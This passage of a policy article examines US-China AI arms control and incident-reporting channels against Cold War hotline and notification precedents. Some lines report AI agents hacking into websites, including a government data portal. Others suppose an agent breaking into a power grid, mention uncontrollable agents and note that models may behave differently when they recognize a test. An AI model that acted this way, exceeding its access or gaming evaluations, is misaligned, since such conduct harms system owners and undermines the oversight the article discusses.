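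They also say that arms control is the wrong kind of tool for AI. It works by counting weapons and capping their number. But the same model can write a legal brief in the morning, help with a fraudulent email campaign at noon and assist in designing proteins in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. A country's strength in AI comes from chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, and in their view "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." (The authors disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument, with their editing.)

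Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China what it needs. The United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips, along with the designs, and have many of the skilled people. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could keep it closer to ten. They want the controls to cover hardware, software, cloud services and the movement of experts.

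Their point about general technology is sound, and people who favor some form of regulation accept much of it. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to large markets. Scharre and Lamberth also think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states could still prohibit or regulate particular uses.

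The argument applies less well to the reference agreement. The agreement requires each side to declare every large training run, whatever its purpose, so monitors would not have to decide whether a model was for lawyers or criminals. It also sets no cap, so it would not slow the United States down. An American government might still object that the leader has more to reveal, and the objection would be stronger if that government believed its lead was decisive.

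Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also casts doubt on the claim that nobody can inspect or limit compute. To deny China advanced chips, the United States has to know where the chips are, including those already sold. If American officials can track them without Beijing's help, inspectors with access to Chinese data centers should be able to track them better. The article describes serious leaks in current controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese organizations sought to use such chips through cloud services. These leaks are a problem for both export controls and a chip inventory.

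Chips that go undetected are a bigger problem for the inventory than for export controls, which supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument. Export controls will still slow China down if they stop most chips, but an inventory that misses a few percent of chips may miss an entire training run.

The charge that China intends to cheat is harder to assess, because the article supports it mainly with China's record in trade and with the conduct of Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A government that expects cheating has reason to insist on good monitoring, or to refuse an agreement that monitoring can't support, but that doesn't mean every agreement would fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if breaking the rules leaves a country worse off than following them, a cautious country gains an advantage over a reckless one. The German case is as much about enforcement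 as detection, since Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the other powers knew of the violations and did nothing.

They have a stronger case when they say that the American and Chinese political systems differ. An American engineer who discovers a secret training run can talk to a journalist or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by doing so. Methods that depend on whistleblowers would therefore probably reveal more about the United States than about China, so an American negotiator would want to rely more on physical evidence.

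Companies on both sides complicate the comparison. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) observes that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write regulations. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would depend on firms that did not negotiate it and that have their own secrets.

IFP would combine denial with preparation for an agreement. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which would give the government more time and leverage. It also wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data center, offer prizes for monitoring tools, and use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. If no agreement follows, the lead and much of the technology would still be useful. But Beijing may conclude from tighter controls that Washington wants a permanent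 advantage, and a government that expects to stay behind has less reason to give up the chance of a secret breakthrough.

American policy in late 2026 leaned toward keeping AI technology from rivals. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the ten countries promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The State Department announced their declaration on 15 November, four days before the planned meeting in Shenzhen, and China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. At the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Even without a cap, the reference agreement would make American companies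 keep records for a body that China helped to run, and Trump would probably count that as regulation.

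## Confidence-building measures without verification

Two months before he spoke in Shenzhen against regulation, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both are confidence-building measures. They don't limit what either country may build or give anyone a right to check anything, so their value depends on whether an unverified notice or message can change what a rival expects.

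### How an unchecked notice can carry information

Suppose two countries often move large numbers of troops near their shared border, and each fears that the other will disguise an attack as an exercise. If neither gives notice, all these movements look alike. Now suppose both promise to announce exercises three weeks ahead. A country that only wants to train announces 95 percent of its exercises and forgets the rest, while a country preparing an attack announces its movements only 20 percent of the time, because notice would give its victim three weeks to prepare.

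An observer who initially put the chance of an attack at 1 percent should raise that estimate to about 14 percent after an unannounced movement and lower it to about 0.2 percent after an announced one. Even without inspections, the notices make normal behavior predictable, so a departure from it stands out. A 14 percent chance of an attack is a good reason to ask about the movement.

Notice is informative only because of the difference between 95 and 20 percent. If an attacker could give notice without harming its plan, it would do so as often as an honest country, and the notice would carry no information. In February 2022 Russia held an announced exercise in Belarus, and officials there said the Russian troops would go home afterward. Days after the exercise was due to end, Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

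Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A government's statement that it means no harm is an example. Letting foreign officers watch an exercise is harder to fake, because an attacker would reveal its preparations to them. Cheap talk can still help when both sides want the same outcome. If two ships are about to collide and one signals that it is turning to starboard, the other has no reason to suspect a lie. But a government that suspects an attack does not know whether the other side wants the same outcome.

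### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. To save time, the Soviets used a radio broadcast to send the letter that ended the crisis. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva that set up a direct link. The link used teleprinters instead of telephones, so leaders had time to translate a message and think before replying. Operators tested it every hour. The memorandum required each side to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it did not require anyone to answer them or tell the truth.

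The first serious use of the Washington-Moscow hotline came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers launched aircraft toward it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviets had ships in the area and could compare his explanation with what the aircraft did. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria.

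The hotline therefore carried threats as well as reassurance, and at least one plainly misleading answer. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help, although Soviet troops had just killed that government's president. The hotline clearly made communication faster, and Johnson's message probably prevented some alarm, but nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war.

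### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low near an American aircraft carrier.

The two navies negotiated the agreement, and their governments signed it on 25 May 1972. It described forbidden conduct in practical terms. Crews were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Ships had to stay out of the other side's formations and use agreed signals to show their intentions. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the final text has none. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers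 from both navies met every year to review incidents.

American officials later reported far fewer serious incidents than in the late 1960s. Large American and Soviet fleets operated close together in the Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a major collision. Relations were improving when the agreement began, which may explain part of the decline in incidents. But the annual meetings continued in the early 1980s, when relations were bad, so the navies evidently found them useful.

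The agreement needed no inspectors because the crew of a harassed ship could identify and film the offending ship. A captain who broke the rules could also expect similar treatment. The rules helped less where the governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The United States claimed a right to sail peacefully through Soviet territorial waters there, which the Soviet Union denied. The two governments settled the dispute the following year by agreeing on a common interpretation of the law.

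### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In August 1975, thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered security in Europe, trade and human rights. They promised to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The Soviet Union's promise applied only to exercises within 250 kilometers of its European borders. Governments could choose whether to invite foreign observers, and the Act described the whole arrangement as voluntary.

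Governments announced many exercises under the Final Act, but Warsaw Pact countries invited observers less often than NATO countries did. In September 1981, while many Poles feared a Soviet intervention, the Soviet Union held a very large exercise called Zapad-81 near Poland. Moscow gave notice but left out some of the information it had promised, and the United States accused it of violating the Final Act. Other governments could easily tell that information was missing because Moscow had promised it, but they had no right to inspect the exercise.

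They obtained that right in Stockholm in September 1986. The new rules compare with the old ones as follows:

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
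| Soviet territory covered | A 250-kilometer strip | Everything west of the Urals |

A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could have inspectors in the area within 36 hours of asking, though the host could keep them away from sensitive sites. States also had to list their exercises in an annual calendar, and promised not to hold the largest ones unless they had announced them up to two years ahead. An attacker would find it very hard to comply with that rule. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, about ten months before inspections of Soviet missile bases began under the INF Treaty.

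The voluntary notices helped prepare for inspection. Negotiators learned from years of using them what information was missing, and inspectors later had something specific to check. But the Soviet Union had refused inspections for decades and accepted them only under Gorbachev. Without his change of policy, the states might have gone on exchanging incomplete notices, however patient they were.

### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

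The US-China dialogue on AI began as part of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, and that its first session took place during their talks of 20 to 23 September 2026. Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement in Washington later that week.

The two governments published very similar accounts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

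| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", and he wrote that Xi seemed to like the term too. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied his account, saying only that it respected the American wording. The choice of term matters little as long as both sides mean the same systems. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a government could avoid reporting an embarrassing failure by claiming that the system involved was too ordinary to count.

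Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Bessent had a somewhat clearer list of subjects for discussion. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups other than states. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, often online.)

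In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent afterward gave two descriptions of an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying first that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing between two trucks.

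According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails," a surprising promise from a president so opposed to regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

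The exchange due by November appears to be separate from the Shenzhen summit. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month, and United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Public reports do not make clear whether the session took place that day or what it produced. Neither government had announced that the incident channel was working.

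### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they come with no enforcement or verification. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as voluntary measures that might reduce secrecy and make accidental escalation less likely.

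The channel is worthwhile if it helps one government interpret something strange that the other's systems have done, even if it slows nobody's research. Lonergan points out that both countries want to win the AI competition but also fear AI's effects on nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Its leaders also worry that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so the two governments may rank the risks differently.

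Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that it may be too early for arms control, because countries are still working out how they want to use AI. Confidence-building measures suit such a period because they can be adopted before anyone decides what to limit.

Some of these measures are easier for a government to fake than others. At sea, both crews knew at once when one ship had cut across the other's bow. A pledge to keep people in charge of military AI is the easiest to fake, because a foreign government can't see whether an officer approved a strike or software launched it. Even an officer who did approve it may have had two seconds to look at a recommendation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance with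 the Shenzhen understanding.

An incident report is harder to fake if it includes something useful. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington says over the channel that it was an accident. It might say so 90 percent of the time after an accident and 80 percent after an attack, so Beijing should lower its estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 47 percent. But suppose Washington also stops the agent and hands over the details the company needs to remove it. An attacker would lose its access by doing this. If an innocent government would help in this way 80 percent of the time and an attacker 20 percent, Beijing's estimate should fall to 20 percent.

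### The Brookings and Fudan proposals

Before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for such emergencies. Both had taken part in unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, they started from the premise that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

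Sisson proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its most important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicitly banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protecting energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two countries could not use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

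These rules resemble the 1972 agreement in naming particular acts and targets, though the victim of a cyberattack may not know who is responsible. If both countries followed them, accidents involving nuclear command systems would become rarer, which could give the victim of one more reason to suspect a deliberate attack. The rules would still be worth having, because fewer accidents would mean fewer dangerous decisions. But they make it more important that the country responsible for an accident can explain it quickly.

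Jiang's other proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents, would serve this purpose. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack. The first government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating.

The risk has some precedent. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar incident was not deliberate. The proposals have no official endorsement, but the two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

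### Unanswered calls

In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts on the existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. This delay is a serious objection to a hotline meant for an exchange between machines that could be over in minutes.

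Asking less of the person who answers the call would help. An officer who says "we are still investigating" has not committed the leadership to anything, so Beijing could authorize that message in advance. The two sides could also agree that engineers would acknowledge every alert within an hour and exchange technical details while leaders decided what to say. Routine use would help too. Hourly tests kept the 1963 link working, and the naval officers who met every year knew their counterparts.

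None of this would make a government talk when it preferred to stay silent, or let people talk as fast as an automated attack moves. Each country would still have to keep its own systems from retaliating before someone had read the message. Choosing He and Bessent also leaves Wu's question open, because although they have the authority to set up a channel, a vice premier who handles trade is not the obvious person to receive an alert about a nuclear command network.

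### Shared words and continuing rivalry

Disagreement about terms is easier to deal with if both governments want to. The states at Helsinki and Stockholm counted troops and tanks instead of arguing about which exercises were threatening. An AI channel could begin with a short list of events that each side must report, such as an agent entering a foreign government's network without permission. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, thinks the most practical places to start are incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups. He expects wider cooperation to be difficult because AI safety is closely tied to competition over chips and advanced models.

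Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Zhao notes that an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for pacing AI development and also for measures to keep the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao thinks Beijing is likely to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits. This rivalry is a strong reason not to expect a treaty soon. It is a weaker reason to doubt an incident channel, which doesn't restrict anyone's access to chips and is most useful between governments that suspect each other.

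Others worry that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up, but Perry World House (2026) argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules about its use in nuclear operations could stay relevant for years. It adds that commercial testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programs. The argument about slow adoption is convincing for nuclear command systems but weaker for agents on the open internet, which a company can release or update without waiting for armed forces to adopt them.

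### Dong's demand for proof

Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University, wants more than notices and promises. Dong rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. Without outside verification, even a sincere safety pledge does little to reassure Washington. Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Dong complains that American terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy as well as descriptions of risk.

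The proposed remedy is testing that outsiders can repeat. Before release, independent evaluators would check whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, records that are hard to alter would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong admits that governments would still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data came from. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a single certificate is not enough. Checks would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

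Dong's plan is a better long-term goal than a hotline, but it requires much more from both governments. They would have to agree on tests and let outsiders run them, and the Chinese and Western scholars who published through the Safe AI Forum in November were still asking how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. The incident channel could start sooner and need not compete with Dong's plan. Johnson's message about the carrier aircraft was useful partly because Soviet ships could watch where the aircraft went. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing agreed to attach a tamper-resistant log to each incident report, the receiving country's engineers could compare it with the traces the agent had left in their own network.
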